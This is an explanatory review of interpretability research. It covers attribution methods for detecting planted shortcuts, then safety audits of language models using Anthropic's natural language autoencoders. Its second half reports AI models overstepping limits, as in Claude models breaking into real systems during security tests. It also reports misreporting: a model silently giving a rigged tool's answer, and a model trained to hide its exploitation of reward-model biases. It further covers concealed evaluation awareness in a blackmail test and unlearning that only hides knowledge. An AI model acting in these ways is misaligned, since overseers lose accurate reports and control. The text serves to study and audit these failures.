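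The model relied so heavily on the shortcut that when the researchers removed the animals and left only sky or bamboo, it still gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time. The ideal map would highlight the background and none of the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this ideal, although two scored below 0.1. Against a looser standard, based partly on each method's own map of the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78. These scores cover only the faulty model, so they don't show whether a sound model's maps would have looked different.

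For the wrong labels, the researchers compared two maps of the same training image, one from a model trained with the correct label and one from a model trained with the wrong label. The maps were very similar, with scores of 0.73 to 0.99. This is expected, because a map shows where the evidence is, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the picture. Ranking training examples by their influence on the model, a different kind of explanation, seemed more promising. In a small trial with 50 examples, the researchers had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find the wrong labels.

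In one experiment, researchers planted a fault in a network that recognized objects in photographs by replacing its parameters with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. Even the first step ruins the network's answers, so a faithful explanation ought to change a great deal. With guided backpropagation and several related methods, the maps of which pixels mattered hardly changed. These methods trace the output back to the pixels layer by layer, as a gradient does, but they alter the calculation and add up mainly positive contributions. Their maps therefore reveal little about the upper layers, which turn what the network has detected into an answer. The collapse in accuracy would be enough to expose this particular fault, but the test is useful for ruling out explanation methods.

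For the unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave small pictures of clothes to a model trained on clothes and to models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs. The gradient maps from the clothes and digit models looked fairly similar, with a score of 0.70. But their rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.001, so comparing maps by eye can be very misleading.

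### People judged the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. Each participant saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. The maps were gradients, Integrated Gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an image. These are the median ratings for three of the five conditions:

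| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels. They also rejected a model with a randomized top layer and a sound model that had to classify breeds it had never seen. In all three cases, they mostly cited the model's wrong predictions as their reason and seldom mentioned the maps.

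The model that relied on the background was harder to judge. The researchers tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, where its predictions were presumably right, so participants had to judge it mainly by the maps. Most noticed that the maps failed to highlight what they expected, but many were still unsure whether to reject the model. With Integrated Gradients, the average rating was slightly higher for this model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81).

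Every participant saw maps, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. Dogs are also familiar to people, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that people might rely less on a model's predictions in a task where they have no expertise.

Making the model transparent does not necessarily solve the problem. Participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues missed large mistakes even when they could see the model's workings. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this was a linear model of house prices. A linear model has no hidden layers for a map to misrepresent, so unfaithful explanations can't have caused the participants to miss the mistakes.

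### Suspected and unsuspected cues

By 2022, researchers had published examples of explanations that exposed shortcuts, but people in experiments struggled to find such shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that in many of the successful cases, someone had already known about or suspected the shortcut. They tested this with models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In each case they tied one class to a planted cue, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

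To test whether a model had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images the model had put in other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the class tied to the cue. They counted a model as faulty if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

A developer who already suspects the tag can look at maps of images that contain it. The ideal map for a faulty model would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely the maps from faulty and sound models matched that ideal.

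| Method | Hands: faulty | Hands: sound | Knees: faulty | Knees: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but almost as much when the model did not. For dogs, the gradient maps of the sound model matched the ideal slightly better than those of the faulty one. A developer who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would therefore often be wrong. The blurred background was harder to detect, with no method scoring above 0.35 even when the model relied on it.

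A developer who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers compared maps of such images from faulty and sound models and concluded that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. The scores support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two models were quite similar (0.64 to 0.75). The other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps did differ. A developer might have noticed the difference, but two sound models might differ just as much, and a map of an X-ray without a tag can't point to the tag.

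The study's other two kinds of explanation also depend on the developer knowing what to look for. In concept activation, a developer collects images that contain a concept, such as a tag, and measures how strongly the model's output for a class responds to that concept in the model's activations. This detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Training-example rankings can help if the developer picks an image with a tag and notices that the most influential training images have tags too.

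The researchers then repeated the quality-tester experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told some participants, chosen at random, about possible misleading cues. This time, one group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
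|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation was effective for uninformed participants, because none led them to reject the faulty model. Only informed participants with concept activation rejected it. But the ratings suggest that explanations had some effect. Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, and each difference was statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or concept activation, they also rated the sound model higher than the faulty one. This doubt might have led a careful developer to investigate, but a median of 3 would probably not by itself stop a company from selling the model.

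### Maps that follow whatever stands out

Guided backpropagation matched the ideal map best in the 2022 study, even though the earlier experiment had shown that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. One possible reason is that a tag has sharp edges, so a method that highlights edges will highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly.

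The researchers used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In one version of the dataset, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a useful cue. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was no help in telling them apart. A third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table shows the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

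| Watermarks in training | Tested on mostly dogs marked | Tested on half of each marked | Tested on none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row had clearly learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated a dog. If attributions reveal what a model has learned, the watermark should matter most in the maps of these networks. To measure this, the researchers divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average importance of all pixels:

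relative importance = (mean importance in the area) / (mean importance in the whole image)

Relative importance was about 2 when the image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, for all three kinds of network and all five attribution methods. Whether the image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from useful or useless watermarks accounted for 2% or 3%. Relative importance was highest for networks trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network, produced similar maps.

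In another test, the researchers reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that high values meant dark pixels. Networks trained on these images were about as accurate as before. But with three of the five methods, adding the watermark now generally lowered the importance assigned to its area, so these methods seem to respond largely to the size of the input numbers.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend far more on salience, meaning how much something stands out in an image, than on how useful it is for the task. This is convincing for their watermarks, but the claim that attributions are largely independent of the model is less certain. The researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against an answer, and this information might have helped to distinguish a cue for "dog" from a distraction. The networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse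 on images that had them, so the watermarks did affect some of their outputs. In the researchers' experiment on the brightness of whole images, one of the five methods responded differently when the networks had learned brightness as a shortcut.

The horse photographs in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study are another reason for caution. Only the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the text tag, and salience alone can't explain why the neural network's heatmap did not, although the two models were of very different types. Clark and colleagues' results also don't affect the evidence from cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

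A method that highlights anything conspicuous will do well in an experiment with a conspicuous cue, so bright tags and logos make explanation methods look better than they are. Clark and colleagues recommend planting cues that blend into the image. The blurred background was such a cue, and the attribution methods in the 2022 study could not reliably detect it.

### Searching for a cue nobody has named

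Several recent methods look for recurring patterns across many explanations, so nobody has to guess the cue or spot it in a single map. The oldest is SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. Delzer and Bender tested it on nine sets of images, eight of them with a planted imbalance. In those eight sets, each of the rarest groups made up only 1% of the images, or eight images in the training set. One such group was smiling people with a faint watermark, in a set where most smiling people had a bold one. SpRAy's clusters were good enough to correct the model with in only five of the nine sets.

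Even this took a lot of manual work, because automatic grouping almost never gave usable results. The researchers instead plotted the heatmaps as points and drew the groups by hand. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubted that someone who didn't know it could have found the same groups.

However, SpRAy sometimes found patterns that nobody had planted. In a set of tissue slides, it separated out images partly covered by a black bar, all from one class. In a set of faces sorted by hair colour, it grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender treated these patterns as distractions from the planted cues, but an auditor would want to know about them. The researchers didn't test whether the models relied on either pattern, so these are promising but unconfirmed leads.

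They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, a way of correcting a shortcut without naming it. A program alters an image until the model changes its answer, and a judge decides whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, the program might make a watermark bolder until the model answers "smiling". The judge sees that the mouth is the same and labels the image "not smiling", and the developers add it to the training data. The judge only has to recognize a smile and does not need to suspect the watermark.

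On one set of faces, this raised average accuracy across the four groups from 51.3% to 79.6%. It was the best of five correction methods on six of the nine sets, but made no difference on one set of tissue slides. Bender is also one of the method's inventors, and a model trained on balanced data replaced a human judge, so an independent test with people would be useful.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a program that automates more of the search. The program silences or masks short pieces of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains in words. A language model summarizes the descriptions of 30 recordings per class as a few recurring sounds, and the program reports a sound if it appears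 in the results from at least three of the six models.

The researchers selected recordings in which two sounds, such as applause and laughter, occurred together naturally, rather than pasting in artificial sounds. They trained a classifier to recognize one of the two sounds, then tested it with and without the other. The scores below average the classifier's success on the target class and on everything else, so guessing would score 0.5.

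| Target and accompanying sound | With it | Without it | What the search reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing about a clock |

The first four classifiers had learned a shortcut, since they did significantly worse without the accompanying sound. The search identified the shortcut in three cases and produced only a vague description of the wind in the other. Researchers had given the program no instructions about what to look for, so this is better evidence than most that a search can find an unsuspected cue.

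The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The search did not report laughter or speech for classifiers trained on clean recordings, but it seems to have examined recordings that did not contain those sounds. A stricter test would be to explain a clean classifier's outputs on recordings with laughter, much as Clark and colleagues tested watermarks on networks that had not learned to use them. The dog classifier is the only case of this kind, because its training recordings included clocks but it did not learn to rely on them. The search also reported an "explosion" in the applause recordings and "sneezing" in the dog recordings, apparently because the audio-language models misidentified the sounds. Bolaños and colleagues expect people to check the search's reports by listening to the recordings, which would catch mistakes like these.

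For images, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, ask a narrower question. An auditor already suspects that a model uses some attribute, such as a patient's sex, and wants to know where in the images it finds the evidence. The auditor trains one extra model to predict sex, and a reference model to do the original task on balanced data. The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their importance to each model. It then calculates

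ρ = corr(r₁, r₂)

where r₁ is the part of the audited model's ranking that the reference model's ranking does not account for, and r₂ is the same for the model that predicts sex. A high ρ suggests that the audited model relies on areas that reveal the patient's sex and that the task does not require. This comparison may also remove some of the effect of salience, since a bright edge would probably rank highly for all three models.

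The researchers then grouped images with similar patterns. In chest X-rays, the areas linked to sex were mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the areas linked to the disease were in the lungs. The researchers also used the groups to pick out the riskiest fifth of new images, which contained considerably more than a fifth of the model's errors. But covering the suspected shortcut areas had inconsistent effects on the accuracy gap between groups of images, so the maps are not always a reliable guide to what the model uses. The method also needs labels for the suspected attribute, and Achara and colleagues leave unknown attributes to other kinds of search.

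Unsuspected cues are still a problem, though a smaller one than in 2022. A search can only find a cue that occurs in the examples it examines, and somebody still has to recognize the result as a fault. Automatic descriptions also require the cue to be put into words, which is easy for laughter but much harder for a slight difference in contrast between two scanners.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

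Planted shortcuts tend to be stronger than natural ones. Delzer and Bender's ninth set of images contained a natural shortcut, which allows a rough comparison. The task was to classify ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop, by their stage of growth. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the model had learned to use size. About 18% of the follicles did not fit this pattern, compared with 2% of the images in the sets with the strongest planted shortcuts. The follicle model was right 48% of the time on its worst group, while the models with the strongest planted shortcuts were right between 2% and 38% of the time on theirs. SpRAy's groups were usable for the follicles but contained many mistakes. A weaker shortcut does less harm, but it may also be harder to detect in the explanations.

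Natural cues are also often harder to recognize as faults. A hospital tag is obviously not a sign of arthritis, but asthma, chest tubes and follicle size all have some real connection with what the model predicts, so a person who saw them in an explanation could think the model was working well. The pneumonia team needed doctors to tell them that the asthma rule was dangerous. People would probably catch fewer natural faults than planted ones, even with an equally faithful explanation.

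In other ways the experiments may be too pessimistic. The participants who judged dog classifiers saw only a few images and could not test the models. A developer with the same doubts could remove the background or the tag from an image and run the model again. Most of the experiments measured whether people would reject a model after seeing an explanation, so they don't show whether the explanation would have led people to run the right test.

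Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using natural cues and controlling only their strength. Bolaños and colleagues did this by choosing recordings in which real sounds overlapped. Zech and colleagues had done something similar with X-rays by changing how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. The differences between the hospitals' images were real, and some were subtle, but the researchers still knew how useful the shortcut was and could train a comparison model that gained nothing from it.

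## Interpretability in safety audits of language models

Auditors of language models also have to look for faults that are harder to provoke than an X-ray model's reliance on a hospital tag. The X-ray model relies on the tag whether or not anyone is testing it, so developers who suspect the tag can paste it onto other images and count how often the answer changes. A language model may have learned an aim its developers didn't intend, such as pleasing whoever grades its answers. It may also behave well only when something in the conversation suggests a test. Neither fault necessarily shows in what the model writes, and the second makes good test results a poor guide to ordinary use.

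"Aim" and "belief" are shorthand here. For example, saying that a model believes a conversation is a test means that its activations carry that information and that the information can affect its output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a safety test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In a simulated workplace, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. The test checks whether Claude will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. That would be reassuring if the model had believed the scenario was real, but much less so if it had recognized a test, and the transcript would look the same either way.

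### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, compares two kinds of evidence about a model. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's output, which includes its written reasoning. Examples are benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Mechanistic evidence comes from the model's internal representations and computations. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray and rerunning the model produces behavioural evidence, while changing an activation and rerunning the model produces mechanistic evidence.

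Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but has a different aim. Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimizes for. No set of tests covers every situation, but this doesn't show that current interpretability methods can fill the gap.

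Evidence from a model's answers can conflict with evidence from its internals. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then check that it answers questions on the subject badly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have thought the training had worked.

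Mechanistic evidence is also easy to misread. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. One of its units is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The unit might represent "male", which would not indicate bias, or "doctor", which would mean the model is biased because it infers gender from profession. The training data can't distinguish these interpretations, so researchers would need new sentences, such as ones about a female doctor or a male nurse. They therefore have to test an interpretation on new inputs, just as they would test a model.

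### Translating activations into text and back

Sparse autoencoders break activations into components that trained researchers still have to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method whose output people can read directly, because it is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the details in May 2026. In their method, an activation is the whole list of numbers that a layer passes on at one token, which is a word or part of a word. The method has four steps:

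1. Researchers run the model they want to study, called the target, on some text and record its activation h at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A second language model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
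4. The researchers calculate the error ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the descriptions, using supervised learning. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and a description gets a higher reward if the reconstructor's error is smaller. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from its initial style.

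Both models started as copies of the target. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then reconstructed an activation from each version. They called the difference between the two Δ and added it to the target's own activation:

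h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. This worked about half the time, with the second line most often ending in "mouse" or "house". The other completions included some very odd lines.

Adding Δ might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. In a more convincing experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit replaced only the words about reward, so it seems to have altered information that the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not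 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoder when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Two of the faults were already visible in the model's outputs, and the auditors wanted to know what caused them.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The researchers looked at five such conversations, each with a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

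They therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies still in the original language, and they later found such data. This is strong confirmation, because the data existed independently of the descriptions. Anyone who had seen the Russian replies could also have searched the training data for prompts and replies in different languages, though they might not have thought of it. People had already detected the fault, so the autoencoder helped only to diagnose it.

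The other fault involved tool use. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

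To check this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each component of a sparse autoencoder contributes to an output. A component for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph supports the claim that the model calculated the answer in advance, but the conclusion about intent, which matters most for safety, is based only on the descriptions.

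### Unstated beliefs about being tested

In the blackmail test, one of the autoencoder's descriptions also read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model wrote nothing of the kind in the transcript. Nobody can directly look up what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed factors that should strengthen or weaken the model's belief that it was being tested, and checked whether their measure of that belief rose or fell accordingly.

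To calculate the measure, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated a description at each one. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and they flagged a transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, it flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations.

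The 5% threshold is rather low. With a sample of 50 transcripts, the true rate for programming transcripts could be as high as 14%. One positive description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a grader that was wrong about one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. An evaluation slightly above the threshold may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

For the second check, the researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This shows that the verbalizer can read such a signal when it is present. It is weaker evidence about beliefs that arise naturally, because the researchers added the signal themselves.

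The third check changed only the prompts. Claude rewrote the questions in eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

The three checks make it likely that the measure responds to a real internal signal. They don't show how strongly the model believes it is in a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss the belief. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned a test in writing more often than the measure detected one. The researchers think this is partly because they sampled only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand, but even descriptions at tokens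 right next to the written remark did not mention a test.

### The audit of a deliberately misaligned model

To test whether the autoencoder helps with a whole audit, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden aim. Its first stage of training, on general text, included invented documents about a University of Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

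The auditor was an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could talk to the model and use various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd habits such as the chocolate was not enough. The table shows what two tools added, depending on which training data the agent could search.

| Searchable training data | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
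|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| First stage only | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The first row matters most, because Anthropic had not reliably seen agents succeed without training data before. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found it described as a case of "known reward model biases". The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect the odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

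The choice of layer probably made success easier. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located a representation of these biases there. The output of an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it too had learned about the invented study. When a description named Oxford, the name might have come from the activation, the verbalizer's memory, or both. An auditor who only wants to find the hidden aim may not mind, but if the name came only from the verbalizer's memory, the description would not be a faithful account of the activation.

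Researchers who planted shortcuts in image classifiers also tested models without planted shortcuts, which let them count false alarms. This benchmark had a single target with a known fault, so it doesn't measure how often agents would report a hidden aim in a model without one.

### Why good reconstruction does not ensure a faithful description

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two models could therefore develop a private code that carried the information in word order or punctuation. In some early runs without the Claude summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. To check for a subtler code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the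 ordinary meaning of the words.

A clearly worded description can still be false. When the target model processed a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. The reconstructor has learned much the same associations as the verbalizer, so it may produce nearly the right activation from a wrong detail on the right subject. The researchers found that false claims were common, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction score improved. This is good evidence that a higher score does not mean more accurate claims.

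Descriptions can also omit what an auditor most wants to know. Suppose a model's belief that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation. Omitting that belief would lower the description's score by only about 0.01, and the actual descriptions already fail to account for 20% to 40% of the variance.

The researchers first trained the verbalizer to write guesses made by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this initial training introduces unknown biases.

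The researchers do offer some rules for reading the descriptions. Claims about the general theme are true more often than specific details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are true more often than those that don't. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers established these rules using claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The rules may not hold for claims about beliefs and aims. For example, if the verbalizer tended to wrongly report suspicion in any unusual scenario, that false claim would also recur from token to token.

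### Anthropic's change of priorities

 

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained a change of direction at Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words. It also continues to do basic research.

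One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, people who read transcripts will miss more of it.

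The other main reason is that Anthropic has had real incidents to investigate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, eventually about 481 million of them, so behavioural evidence was enough to detect them. It is harder to establish whether a model still believed it was in a simulation when it broke into a real system. A model that knew the system was real would be much more worrying, and Lindsey argues that interpretability is a natural way to investigate this.

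Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving safety problems directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, explained that it now measures its progress on tasks with testable results.

Neither change shows that a full understanding of neural networks is impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying individual units, often called neurons. People could interpret almost none of the units in the last layer of a well-known early image model, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to language models with trillions of parameters, but only as a working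 hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding each unit is only a step towards understanding what a whole model will do.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Simpler methods often match or outperform interpretability tools, as they did on the benchmark for changing a language model's behaviour that Orgad and colleagues cite. In the audit of the misaligned model, agents with search access to the data from the first stage of training searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

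Auditors could also check whether a model believes it is being tested by asking it whether the conversation came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is preferable because the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had not put together earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct comparison would be more convincing. They also mention linear probes, small linear classifiers trained on labelled activations to recognize a property. A probe takes much less compute to run than the autoencoder, which writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, or some five million for a 10,000-token transcript.

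The researchers compared their method with a simpler one for a different purpose, training models to answer questions about activations. The simpler method trained a model to reproduce the words that came just before an activation. It often did about as well and required fewer resources, though some models trained this way kept reproducing text instead of answering the question.

Shone and Dunlap's results are similarly mixed. They used single units of a network to detect harmful text without extra training. The units generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

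Classifiers and questions suit faults that somebody already suspects, because a classifier needs examples of the fault and a question has to name it. Someone investigating the Russian replies would probably not have asked whether the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. The autoencoder is most useful early on, when auditors don't know what to ask. Once they have a hypothesis, a method that takes fewer resources may test it better.

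### Unfamiliar data and false confidence

Interpretations that hold on one kind of data can fail on another. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder component that researchers had identified in chat conversations. It seemed to represent a model's refusal to answer, but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a component can also have different effects on similar inputs, or affect several behaviours at once. Lee and colleagues conclude that many current interpretations are too unstable for reliable debugging.

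Natural language autoencoders may have the same weakness. About 95% of the text used to train Anthropic's autoencoders resembled the general text from a model's first stage of training, but auditors mostly apply the autoencoders to conversations and long agent tasks. The language-switching case shows that they can work on such material, but not how often they fail.

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. An auditor could easily become falsely confident after reading hundreds of fluent descriptions and finding nothing suspicious. The autoencoder missed a belief that Opus 4.6 had put in writing, and it missed the root cause of Haiku's behaviour when used at the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden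 behaviour.

A clean audit is more reassuring when the method catches a larger share of faults. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that the audit raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. If it catches 60% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability of one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it catches only 20%, the probability is still about 8.6%. Researchers can't estimate the share an audit catches from one deliberately misaligned model. They would need many models with different hidden aims, sound models for comparison, and auditors who did not know which were which.

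## What accreditation requires and whether tested performance is enough

No test or audit can rule out every fault, but regulators, banks and hospitals still have to decide which models to allow. As of December 2026, the main European and American rules do not require a model to be transparent in any of Lipton's senses. Some require reasons for individual decisions, and others require documentation and evidence of performance.

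### The EU AI Act

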